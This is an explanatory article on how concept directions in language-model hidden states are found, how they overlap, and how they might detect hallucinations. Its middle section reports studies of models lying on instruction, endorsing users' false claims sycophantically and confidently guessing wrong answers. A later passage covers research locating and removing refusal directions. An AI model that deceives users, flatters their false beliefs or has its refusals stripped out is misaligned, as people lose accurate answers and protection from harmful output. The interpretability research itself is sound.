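# Overlapping concept directions in language models and the detection of hallucinations

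## What are a hidden state, a concept direction and a hallucination?

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for each possible next piece, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called its hidden state, which are shaped by training rather than designed by a programmer. Researchers can read parts of this state. Many concepts, such as whether a statement is true or whether a film review is favourable, vary along a straight line through the space of these numbers, called a concept direction. Directions for different concepts can overlap. Some researchers hope to use this geometry to detect, before a model starts writing, that its answer will be a hallucination, meaning fluent text that is factually wrong or unsupported.

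### From the question to the first word

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, put thousands of questions like this one to open models: "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" A model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 32. In each layer an attention step brings information into a token's vector from the tokens before it, never from those after it, and a small network known as an MLP then transforms each vector on its own. Both steps add to what is already there. In the notation of Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, with light changes:

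h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state, or activation, of token i after layer l, and a and m are the outputs of the attention step and the MLP. The running sum for one token is its residual stream. A 12-token prompt produces 384 hidden states in a 32-layer model, so a claim about "the" hidden state is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies the token and the layer.

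Attention lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so only the last prompt token's hidden states can draw on the whole question. After the top layer, the model multiplies that token's hidden state by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Decoding means choosing a token from those probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the text, computes its hidden states, and repeats the process for the next token.

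In models tuned for chat, the last prompt token usually belongs to a fixed marker that opens the model's reply, not to the question. Huan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia and applied the final vocabulary matrix to the middle layers. They saw candidate answers such as "Sydney" at the marker tokens before the model had written anything.

Studies differ in which token's hidden state they read. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use the last prompt token, before the model has generated any of the answer. Huan and colleagues also score each answer token as the model produces it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, attach a complete candidate answer to the question and read the final token of the combined text. A detector that reads a finished answer can use information in that answer, so its success is not evidence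 that the same signal existed earlier. For longer texts, researchers must also choose how to reduce many token vectors to one. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tried the last token, the average over tokens and the maximum over tokens on financial texts, and the best option depended on the topic.

### The linear representation hypothesis

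The idea that networks store concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that its meaning often differs between papers.

The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, and it is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form covers only some concepts. It has plenty of support, but it is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one location inside it, one concept and one dataset. Their example is a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers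 in a hidden state, could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers instead defined the concept as "my" stones versus "yours", accuracy on the same board reached 99%.

They also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A successful probe shows that information is present in a linear form, but an intervention is needed to determine whether the model relies on that information when it answers.

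### Finding a direction, with four small vectors

Suppose hidden states had two numbers each instead of thousands, and four questions left these states at the last prompt token:

| Question | Hidden state | Model's answer | Score along (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 5) | right | 5.5 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | right | −0.5 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | wrong | 0.5 |
| 4 | (−3, 0) | wrong | −5.5 |

The simplest way to find a concept direction is the difference of means. The hidden states for the two right answers average (4, 4) and those for the two wrong ones average (0, 1), so the direction is (4, 3), a vector of length 5. To score a question, we subtract the midpoint of the two averages, (2, 2.5), from its hidden state. We then multiply each number in the result by the matching number in (4, 3), add the products, and divide by 5. For question 1, this gives (5 × 4 + 2.5 × 3) / 5 = 5.5. This score is a projection,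 which measures how far a hidden state lies along the direction.

The direction's quality as a detector can be measured by AUROC, the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score. Here that is three pairs out of four, so the AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues obtained 0.804 with the same method, using real hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B and trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it needs no threshold, and a high value does not mean that the scores are probabilities.

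A logistic-regression probe instead adjusts its weights until the weighted sum predicts the labels as well as possible. If a straight line can separate the classes, the probe tends towards the line with the widest gap on either side. For these four points, this gives the direction (−1, 3), along which both right answers score 8 and both wrong ones score 3, so the AUROC is perfect. This direction works because it is at a right angle to (3, 1), the direction along which the states within each class spread out for reasons unrelated to being right.

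The cosine similarity of the two directions is (4 × −1 + 3 × 3) / (5 × √10), or about 0.32, which is an angle of about 72 degrees. Two standard methods, applied to the same data for the same concept, gave directions that are far from parallel. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this situation and argues that the difference of means is the better estimate of the concept, because logistic regression tilts away from any other feature that interferes. The cosine between the directions for two concepts therefore depends partly on how researchers extracted them.

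The third recipe uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Huan and colleagues wrote 200 pairs, each with one prompt inviting a truthful statement and one inviting an untruthful statement. They subtracted the hidden states within each pair and took the leading direction of the differences, which is the direction along which the differences extend furthest. If questions 1 and 3 above were one such pair and questions 2 and 4 another, both differences would be (4, 3), and the irrelevant spread would cancel. Any other difference between the paired prompts does not cancel, including the fact that one contains an instruction to lie.

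A cosine near zero between a hidden state and a concept direction does not show that the concept is absent from the text. Hazenoot and colleagues measured environmental content in sentences with the model Gemma-4-31B-it. The average cosine was about −0.009, almost a right angle, yet the tiny differences in cosine between sentences ranked them with an AUROC of 0.975. Neither this cosine nor the angle between two directions measures how similar two finished answers are, which a researcher can judge from the words alone.

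Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model runs and watches the output. Marks and Tegmark learned truth directions from statements about cities and added them while LLaMA-2-13B evaluated false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. The direction from the difference of means scored 0.77 and the one from logistic regression scored 0.13, although the two probes classified the statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the large advantage of the difference of means did not hold in both models.

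### Hallucination, lie and sycophancy

A model may name Sydney as the capital of Australia for any of several reasons, and a reader cannot tell which from the answer alone.

A model that gives a false answer may have guessed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute this to training and testing that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The prompt did not call for a falsehood, but the model produced a plausible answer when it had no reliable one, which is the central case of hallucination.

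The user may instead have written "Tell a lie". The model then gives a false answer because it was told to, though it answers correctly when asked plainly. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and aims to make the receiver accept it as true. It treats the model's consistent answers under neutral questioning as its beliefs, so a false belief counts as inaccuracy, not dishonesty. An instructed lie fits this definition poorly, because a user who asked for a falsehood is unlikely to be deceived by it. Findings about instructed lies may not apply to a model that misleads someone under pressure.

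The user may also have remarked that the capital is surely Sydney. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim because the user appears to support it, when the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. The usual test compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, kept only questions that a model answered correctly without an opinion and wrongly once the user had named a wrong option. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion began to influence the last prompt token around layer 12, and the answer formed from layer 17 on.

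Sycophantic models may be giving the user's word too much weight as evidence, rather than hiding what they know in order to please. Shapira and colleagues found support for this explanation when they told four frontier models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false claim still swayed the models about as much as before.

"What the model knows" is itself hard to define. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) repeat a question the model got wrong, varying the wording, instructions and decoding settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, after the people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. The test is biased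 towards illusions, because one more rephrasing can always turn a confabulation into an illusion, but never the reverse. Still, it shows that some hallucinations occur on questions the model can answer.

### How an answer gets the label "hallucinated"

Every detector is trained or tested on answers already marked as right or hallucinated. The easiest way to mark an answer is to compare its words with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common measure, scores the longest sequence of words that the two share, and many studies accept any answer that scores above 0.3. Suppose the question is which country Hungerford is in, and the reference answer is "United Kingdom". "The UK" shares no word with the reference and is marked as a hallucination, while "United States" shares one word of two, scores 0.5 and is accepted.

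Many researchers now have a second language model judge the meaning of an answer instead of measuring word overlap. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares both methods with human verdicts on 200 answers and reports agreement of 0.142 for word overlap and 0.723 for the judge. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods conflicted, which probably widens the gap. Even so, the choice of method greatly affects detectors' measured performance. With Mistral 7B, the same detector, which scores answers by how improbable their words were under the model, had an AUROC of 0.852 under word-overlap labels and 0.584 under the judge's labels. Judges can do better than 0.723 suggests. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that also take images, GPT-4 matched the human consensus on 97% of 200 examples.

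Kim and colleagues use repeated sampling, which takes more work than grading one answer because each question needs about ten rephrasings before the labels become stable. But it separates errors that a single grade would group together.

How a study labels "I don't know" may matter most. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination. *CHORD* (2026), another study of detection, puts refusals in the same class as correct answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues mark refusals as wrong, and they found that the questions the model refused lay at the far negative end of their direction, beyond those it simply got wrong. Some of the measured performance must therefore come from predicting refusals, which mislead nobody. When Kim and colleagues re-examined 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detectors flagged admissions of uncertainty more often than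 confident errors.

### The factual direction and the correctness direction

Marks and Tegmark took the hidden state at the closing punctuation of complete statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". That statement is false regardless of which model processes it. The direction that separates true statements from false ones is the factual direction, though researchers dispute whether a model has only one.

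A question is neither true nor false, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked at the last prompt token for a correctness direction, which separates the questions a given model will get right from those it will get wrong. The label depends on both the question and the model, since a large model may correctly say where Hungerford is and a small one may not. Evidence that a model's hidden states separate true statements from false ones is therefore not evidence that they indicate, before the model answers, whether its answer will be false.

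Researchers do not always follow this distinction when naming directions. Armstrong and colleagues also use the term "correctness direction", but they compute it from correct and incorrect answers already attached to the question. Their direction is closely related to the factual direction, and its AUROC of 0.693 measures how well it detects hallucinations in answers that already exist.

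## Why do directions for different concepts overlap, and when does that do harm?

Two concept directions can overlap because the model has more concepts than dimensions, because the concepts occur together in text, because the model uses the same internal computation for both, or because the researcher's examples mixed something else into a direction. These causes produce overlaps of different sizes, many of them harmless. Any two directions also overlap a little by chance, so a measured cosine has to be compared with a chance baseline.

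### How much overlap chance produces

Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, with either sign equally likely. If the axes are rotated so that the first vector lies along axis 1, the cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, so the typical cosine is about 1/64, or 0.016. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above the baseline only if it exceeds twice 1/√d, which would be about 0.031 here.

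That threshold is often too easy to pass, because real hidden states do not spread evenly in all directions. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) measures the spread with the participation ratio, the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same pattern of variation. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the main axes of the data, the ratio is (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²). It equals d if the states vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary along a single line. Two random vectors with that pattern of variation have a typical cosine of about one over the square root of the ratio. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a ratio of 100 gives a typical cosine of 0.1, compared with 0.016 if the states varied equally in every direction. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes evenly random directions as preserving "nothing but scale", so researchers also use stricter baselines, such as directions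 computed from shuffled labels.

A cosine near zero is also weak evidence. Lee and colleagues note that even random concepts are nearly at right angles in a space this large, so a near-right angle between the directions for truth and politeness would not show that the model has learned to keep them apart.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. In the paper's opening example, a network had to compress five input features into two dimensions and then rebuild all five. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important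 at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and non-neighbouring ones −0.81. A single feature with value 1 therefore also produces false readings of 0.31 and −0.81, called interference, for absent features. The network removes most of this interference with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and a small negative bias, which cancels weak positive readings.

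The method works because the features are rare. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two cases. In the first, only one of two features is present, and the network must not detect the other. In the second, both are present and their signals mix. If two unrelated features each occur in 1% of texts, the first case arises in about 2% of texts and the second in 0.01%.

Large spaces also allow superposition with little overlap, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. When vectors far outnumber dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least about 1/√d in absolute value, according to a bound from signal theory used by Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. This minimum is no higher than the chance level. They also examined the final vocabulary matrix, which has one row per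 token, in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families of open models. The average squared cosine between rows fell roughly as 1/d, so typical overlaps in real models also shrink roughly as 1/√d.

Tokens differ from concepts such as truth, and rarer features had larger overlaps in Liu and colleagues' toy models. Still, crowding poorly explains a cosine of −0.4 between two common concepts in 4,096 dimensions, because its magnitude is about 26 times what is typical for two random directions.

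### Concepts that occur together

Larger overlaps can come from the training text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text, and trained small networks to compress and rebuild these lists. A network rebuilds word i as

ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the word's direction, fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, bᵢ is a bias, and the sum runs over all other words. The sum is the interference. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, a positive product between their directions makes the presence of "December" help to rebuild "Christmas". The overlap then carries useful information, and the ReLU and bias suppress much of the error when only one of the words is present.

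Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, had found that their networks put correlated features at right angles if there was room, and side by side only if there was not. The difference seems to come from the data. Words in real text vary together in a few broad patterns, such as seasons or sports, which a network can store in fewer dimensions by letting related words share directions. Prieto and colleagues saw clear clusters of related words with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800. Adding weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, restored the clusters at 800.

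Retraining a model should reproduce overlap that reflects the data, but not necessarily overlap from crowding. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tests this by training ten toy models on each kind of data and correlating the cosines between feature directions across models. The correlation was about 0.17 when the inputs were unrelated and 0.80 to 0.92 when they all varied together in a common pattern. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls overlap from crowding incidental interference and overlap that reflects the data structural interference. It argues that researchers should not try to remove structural interference, because it is information about how concepts relate.

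Related concepts can remain distinguishable. *From Stories to Features* (2026) examined 1,036 concept directions in three language models and found that the distance from each direction to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated error in the direction itself.

### A shared computation

A model might estimate how trustworthy a source is, then use that estimate both to assess a claim and to determine whether to agree with the user. The directions for truth and agreement would then overlap because both include the estimate. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

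The closest result to a shared computation comes from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. When two features a and b always appeared together and there was room for only one, the network stored their combination, (a + b)/√2, and discarded the difference, (a − b)/√2. The two features then shared one direction, so later computation could not separate them. But this is an example of shared storage. Demonstrating a shared computation would require changing the intermediate result inside a real model and seeing both concepts change. The cosine between two concept directions is not enough, because correlated training data could produce the same angle.

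### Contaminated examples

Extracted directions may also overlap because of how they were measured, even when the model's own directions do not. Suppose the model's directions for truth, adaptation to a user and text length are at right angles. A researcher collects true and false statements that differ by 2 units along truth, but the true ones are also longer, by 1 unit along length. The difference of means then combines both directions in that 2-to-1 ratio. If the examples of adaptation also differ by 2 units along adaptation and 1 unit along length, the cosine between the two extracted directions is 1/5, or 0.2. Text length accounts for all of this overlap, which is about 13 times the chance value in 4,096 dimensions.

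In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) studied how well a difference of means recovers a known direction. They built artificial hidden states by summing a target direction and 20 to 120 other active directions, in spaces of 512 to 5,120 dimensions. The full set of directions was up to 100 times larger than the number of dimensions, and the limit on the cosine between any two directions ranged from 0.04 to 0.24. Each of the 6,000 runs used 400 pairs of examples in which the target was stronger on one side on average.

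They then computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the two class averages divided by the total variance within the classes. The rank correlation with the cosine between the extracted and true directions was 0.91 for this ratio, −0.33 for the number of active directions, and −0.01 for the permitted overlap. Superposition thus seems to have degraded the extracted direction only a little, while weak contrast between the classes degraded it a lot.

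The ratio is useful because a researcher can compute it without knowing the true direction. Across six real models and 38 datasets, it had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the extracted direction steered the model. But the artificial background directions had the same distribution in both classes, so the test covers only random contamination. The ratio would not expose the length problem above, where a large, consistent difference could give a high ratio and a wrong direction. Adding more examples of the same kind would not help, nor would checking that two random halves of the data give the same answer.

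### What a shift does to a readout

Suppose that the overlap is real. Let f be a factual direction of length 1, and let the readout be the projection of a hidden state h on f, with positive values meaning "true". Something in the prompt, such as a user's history, then moves the hidden state by a vector v. The new readout is

(h + v) · f = h · f + |v| cos θ

where |v| is the length of the shift and θ is its angle to f. Starting from 2.0, a shift of length 6 with a cosine of −0.4 changes the readout by −2.4 and flips its sign. With a cosine of −0.02, the same shift hardly matters.

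| Readout before | Length of shift | Cosine with f | Readout after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2.0 | 6 | −0.02 | 1.88 |
| 2.0 | 2 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5.0 | 6 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| 2.0 | 150 | −0.02 | −1.0 |

Harm therefore depends on the angle, the size of the shift and the margin, which is how far the readout was from zero before the shift. A paper that reports only a cosine leaves out the size of the shift and the margin. The last row shows that even an overlap near the chance level can flip a readout if the shift is large enough. The sign of the cosine also matters, since a shift with a positive cosine moves the readout for false statements towards "true".

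If every hidden state in a test set shifts by the same v, all readouts change by the same amount. Their ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same, but a detector with a fixed threshold may now mislabel many of the hidden states. A flipped readout changes the model's answer only if later layers use f or something that changes with it.

### Overlap that matters and overlap that does not

The usual definition of interference, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also gives, depends only on whether two directions are at right angles. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that this leaves out how the model's concepts are used. They work with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If direction dᵢ has strength zᵢ in a given hidden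 state, the effective interference between two directions is the average of (dᵢ · dⱼ) zᵢ zⱼ over the data. It splits into three factors:

I = ρ × π × M

Here ρ is the cosine between the directions, π is the fraction of hidden states in which both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths in those states. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 that are never active together have an effective interference of zero. Two directions with a cosine of 0.05 that are both active in 20% of states, with an average product of 4, have an effective interference of 0.04. A pair with a cosine of 0.4, joint activity in 1% of states and an average product of 10 has the same effective interference, although it interacts rarely and strongly. For this reason, Costa and Tolooshams report the factors as well as their product.

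Positive interference is here called constructive, and negative interference destructive. The terms refer only to whether the interference between the two contributions increases or reduces the squared length of the rebuilt vector, so constructive interference can still make the reconstruction worse.

The main experiments used hidden states from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 768 dimensions, to train four types of sparse autoencoder on 200 million tokens. Each autoencoder had 16,384 directions, with about 40 active at a time. During training, the total squared overlap in the dictionary rose, while squared effective interference fell from its peak. A purely geometric measure would have shown interference getting worse throughout.

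They explain the overlap by arguing that training pushes two directions apart only on examples where both are active. For a simplified autoencoder with two active directions, they prove that a small training step reduces the squared cosine between them by an amount proportional to ρ² |zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ|². Training does not push apart directions that are never active together, and their overlap does no harm.

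The overlap also depended on the autoencoder's design. In the most constrained version, the network had to use the same direction to detect and rebuild each concept, and pairs of concepts that were often active together ended up nearly at right angles. When the network could use separate directions, many of these pairs kept a positive cosine, but their detectors hardly responded to each other's concepts. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but a detector with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the first and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the second, so it detects the first concept without cross-talk. The tilt away from interfering features that Marks and Tegmark described in logistic regression has the same effect.

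A learned bias also helped by cancelling the average cross-talk, though not its variation between inputs, and a learned gain helped by turning down detectors that received too much of it. In the version with separate directions, constructive and destructive terms together made up 40–50% of the squared length of the rebuilt vectors, or 15–25% after cancellation. Considerable overlap is evidently compatible with good reconstruction, since this version left 8.3% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained in one type of autoencoder, against 11.8% for the constrained version.

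The general pattern recurred on images of handwritten digits, and autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2-2B also had substantial effective interference. But the measure describes the dictionary that an autoencoder happens to learn, and retraining with another random seed gave quite different dictionaries, with an average cosine of only 0.43 to 0.71 between a direction and its best match. The experiments also did not test whether interference changes what a language model writes. For the factual direction, the results are a reason to check how often a shift occurs on factual questions and how large it is, but they do not provide an estimate of the damage.

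### Why a right angle does not prove independence

If two directions r and v are at right angles, removing v from a hidden state leaves its projection on r unchanged at that layer, but can still change the projection on r at later layers. Suppose a hidden state has a projection of 2 on each direction, and the next layer adds ReLU(2 + 2 − 3) = 1 along r, raising that projection to 3. If v is removed first, the layer adds ReLU(2 + 0 − 3) = 0, and the projection on r stays at 2.

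Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed this with directions that control whether a model refuses a harmful request. They took the difference-of-means direction for refusal and searched for a second direction, at a right angle to the first, that also controlled refusal. On 128 harmful instructions, removing either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

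They therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leave the cosine between the hidden state and the other direction unchanged at every layer. When they added this requirement to their search, they found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that was almost perfectly independent of the original one by this test.

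## How is the overlap between two directions measured?

The cosine between two directions depends on where in the model a researcher reads the hidden states, how the researcher extracts the directions and which examples go in. A measurement that others can repeat and interpret takes six steps:

1. Pick a layer and a token position, and use them for both directions.
2. State the extraction method and the examples.
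3. Extract both directions and compute their cosine, with its sign.
4. Shuffle the labels, extract the directions again and recompute the cosine, many times over, to find out what chance produces.
5. Split the examples into random halves, extract each direction from both halves and compare it with itself, to find out how high a cosine the data allow.
6. Repeat the measurement at other layers.

### How noise lowers a cosine

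Two estimates of the same direction rarely have a cosine of 1, because each comes from a limited number of examples and contains random error. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a split-half ceiling, the cosine between estimates of one direction from two halves of the patients. If that ceiling is only 0.5, a cosine of 0.45 between two different directions is close to the highest value one could expect even if the directions were the same.

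Comparing a cosine with its ceiling can change the conclusion. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) examines emotion directions in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers. When the two directions being compared came from different halves of the speakers, anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. These values are so close that the two directions could hardly be told apart with these data, although 0.60 alone would suggest two related but distinct emotions. Sadness was clearly distinct, since its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. When both directions came from all ten speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the shared voices.

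A researcher can correct a cosine for random error. Let each extracted direction be the true one plus an error that is independent of everything else. In a large space the errors are nearly perpendicular to the true directions and to one another, so they lengthen the vectors but hardly change their product. This gives

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(rₐ r_b)

where the reliability r is the share of a vector's squared length that comes from the true direction. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this formula to correlations, along with the Spearman–Brown correction, r = 2h / (1 + h), which turns a split-half value h into the reliability of the full sample. The same algebra works for differences of means, because halving the number of examples doubles the squared error. It is only approximate for logistic regression.

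For example, suppose two directions have split-half cosines of 0.5 and 0.6, and the observed cosine between them is 0.30. Their reliabilities are 0.67 and 0.75, and the square root of the product is 0.71. Dividing 0.30 by 0.71 gives a corrected cosine of 0.42.

The correction fails if the two errors are related, which happens when a researcher subtracts the average of the same neutral examples from both concept averages. Suppose A, B and N are the averages of three equally large random samples from one population. A − N and B − N both contain the error in N, so their cosine is about 0.5 even though there is no concept to find. Correcting for noise would make this false overlap larger. Using separate neutral examples for each direction avoids the problem.

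The clinical study adds a check on whether two directions really differ. If they are the same, subtracting one from the other leaves mostly noise, and projections on the remainder should give an AUROC near 0.5 for new patients. An AUROC well away from 0.5 is evidence of a real difference, even if the cosine is high.

### How shuffled labels show what chance produces

A label-permutation test gives a stricter baseline than 1/√d because it keeps the real hidden states, which vary more along some directions than others. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the true and false labels, extracts both directions again and computes the cosine between them. If 4 of 999 shuffles give a cosine at least as high as the cosine from the original labels, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.005.

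*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compares emotional dimensions between languages, using word vectors rather than hidden states, and pairs this test with a second one. The second test pools the words from both languages, shuffles their language labels and fits a direction to each resulting group. Because the groups are random halves of one pool, the cosines between their directions cluster near 1, and a real cosine far below them suggests that the two languages' directions differ. Two directions can pass both tests, which means they overlap more than chance but are not the same. Differences between the word lists themselves can also affect the second test.

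A shuffle test has to repeat the whole extraction each time the labels are shuffled, because a direction fitted to a set of labels partly follows those labels by construction. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) uses 20,000 shuffles to test a direction that orders 75 social roles by scale. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the direction was kept fixed, but weaker when it was rebuilt after each shuffle.

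A permutation test also needs enough possible arrangements. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, extracted directions for risk-taking by nine methods in four open models. They classed two of these directions as affecting how much risk a model took in games and five as affecting how risk-seeking it described itself in questionnaires. The average absolute cosine was 0.35 to 0.53 higher within these groups than between them. But there are only 21 ways to divide seven directions into two and five, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. The p-value was at this minimum in all four models, so the size of the difference in cosine is the better evidence.

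### Why the cosine comes before the average over layers

A concept's direction changes from layer to layer. In the risk-taking study, the absolute cosine between a direction and its own counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, and at eight layers it had fallen nearly to the random level. One of the nine methods was an exception. An average over layers therefore mixes vectors that may have little in common. With two layers, the product of two summed directions is

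(a₁ + a₂) · (b₁ + b₂) = a₁ · b₁ + a₂ · b₂ + a₁ · b₂ + a₂ · b₁

The last two terms compare one concept at one layer with the other concept at a different layer, and they have no clear meaning. Kocielnik and colleagues avoid them by taking the cosine within each layer and then averaging the cosines. On their data, the two conventions gave values that differed by a factor of about eight.

The reported averages use absolute values, which hides the sign of the cosine. A cosine of 0.4 at half the layers and −0.4 at the rest would average 0.4 rather than zero. The sign matters for the factual direction because it determines which way a shift moves the readout. Comparisons between models should use relative depth rather than layer number, since layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B.

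The overlap depended much less on the layer than on the examples the directions came from. In a regression on 1,296 cosines, the types of examples used for the two directions explained 60% of the variation, relative depth another 4.5% and the model 0.6%.

### How the extraction method changes the overlap

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, compared extraction methods on the same 1,255 questions about climate change. They wanted to steer a model towards four values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. For each method, they collected the cosines between directions in a Gram matrix G, whose entry Gᵢⱼ is the dot product dᵢ · dⱼ of two unit-length directions.

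The condition number summarises the matrix as its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. It equals 1 if all directions are at right angles. For two directions with a positive cosine c, it is (1 + c) / (1 − c), which gives 1.5 for a cosine of 0.2 and 9 for a cosine of 0.8. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 20 were as follows.

| Extraction method | Cosines between the values | Condition number |
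|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression probe | −0.11 to 0.20 | 1.75 |
| Average difference between persona and neutral prompts | 0.58 to 0.80 | 16.37 |
| Difference within a single pair of prompts | 0.14 to 0.73 | 11.45 |
| Leading direction of the paired differences | 0.26 to 0.77 | 11.33 |

The probe gives a cosine of 0.14 between social justice and duties to future generations, which would suggest that the model keeps the two nearly separate. The average difference between prompts gives 0.76 for the same pair. Much of that overlap comes from a component that all four prompt-based directions share, which has the largest eigenvalue (76% of the total). Pan and colleagues interpret this component as a general tendency to be opinionated. It may also reflect the presence of a persona in the prompt, since each direction is a difference from the same neutral prompts.

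The methods also define the concepts differently. The probe separates questions that involve a value from questions that do not, while the prompt-based directions capture what changes when the model is told to emphasise that value. The cosine between the two directions for the same value was only 0.01 to 0.09. Pan and colleagues treat these cosines as no larger than chance, but six of the twelve, though still small, exceed 0.031, the 95th percentile for random directions in their simulation.

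The sign of a leading direction is arbitrary, so the sign of its cosine with another direction is too. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the leading direction for social justice had cosines of −0.22, −0.40 and −0.66 with the other three. Reversing that one vector makes all six cosines positive. Reversing a direction doesn't change the condition number, but adding directions increases it. For directions computed as average differences between prompts, it rose from 24 with four values to 330 with twelve in the same model, so condition numbers are comparable only between sets of equal size.

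Steering can test whether these overlaps matter. Adding one unit of direction i raises the projection on direction j by G_ij. Pan and colleagues cancel this effect by taking the steering weights from the inverse of the Gram matrix G. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, raising only the projection on the first by 1 requires adding about 2.78 units of the first direction and subtracting about 2.22 units of the second. The projection on the first then rises by 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22, or about 1, and the projection on the second by 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22, or about 0.

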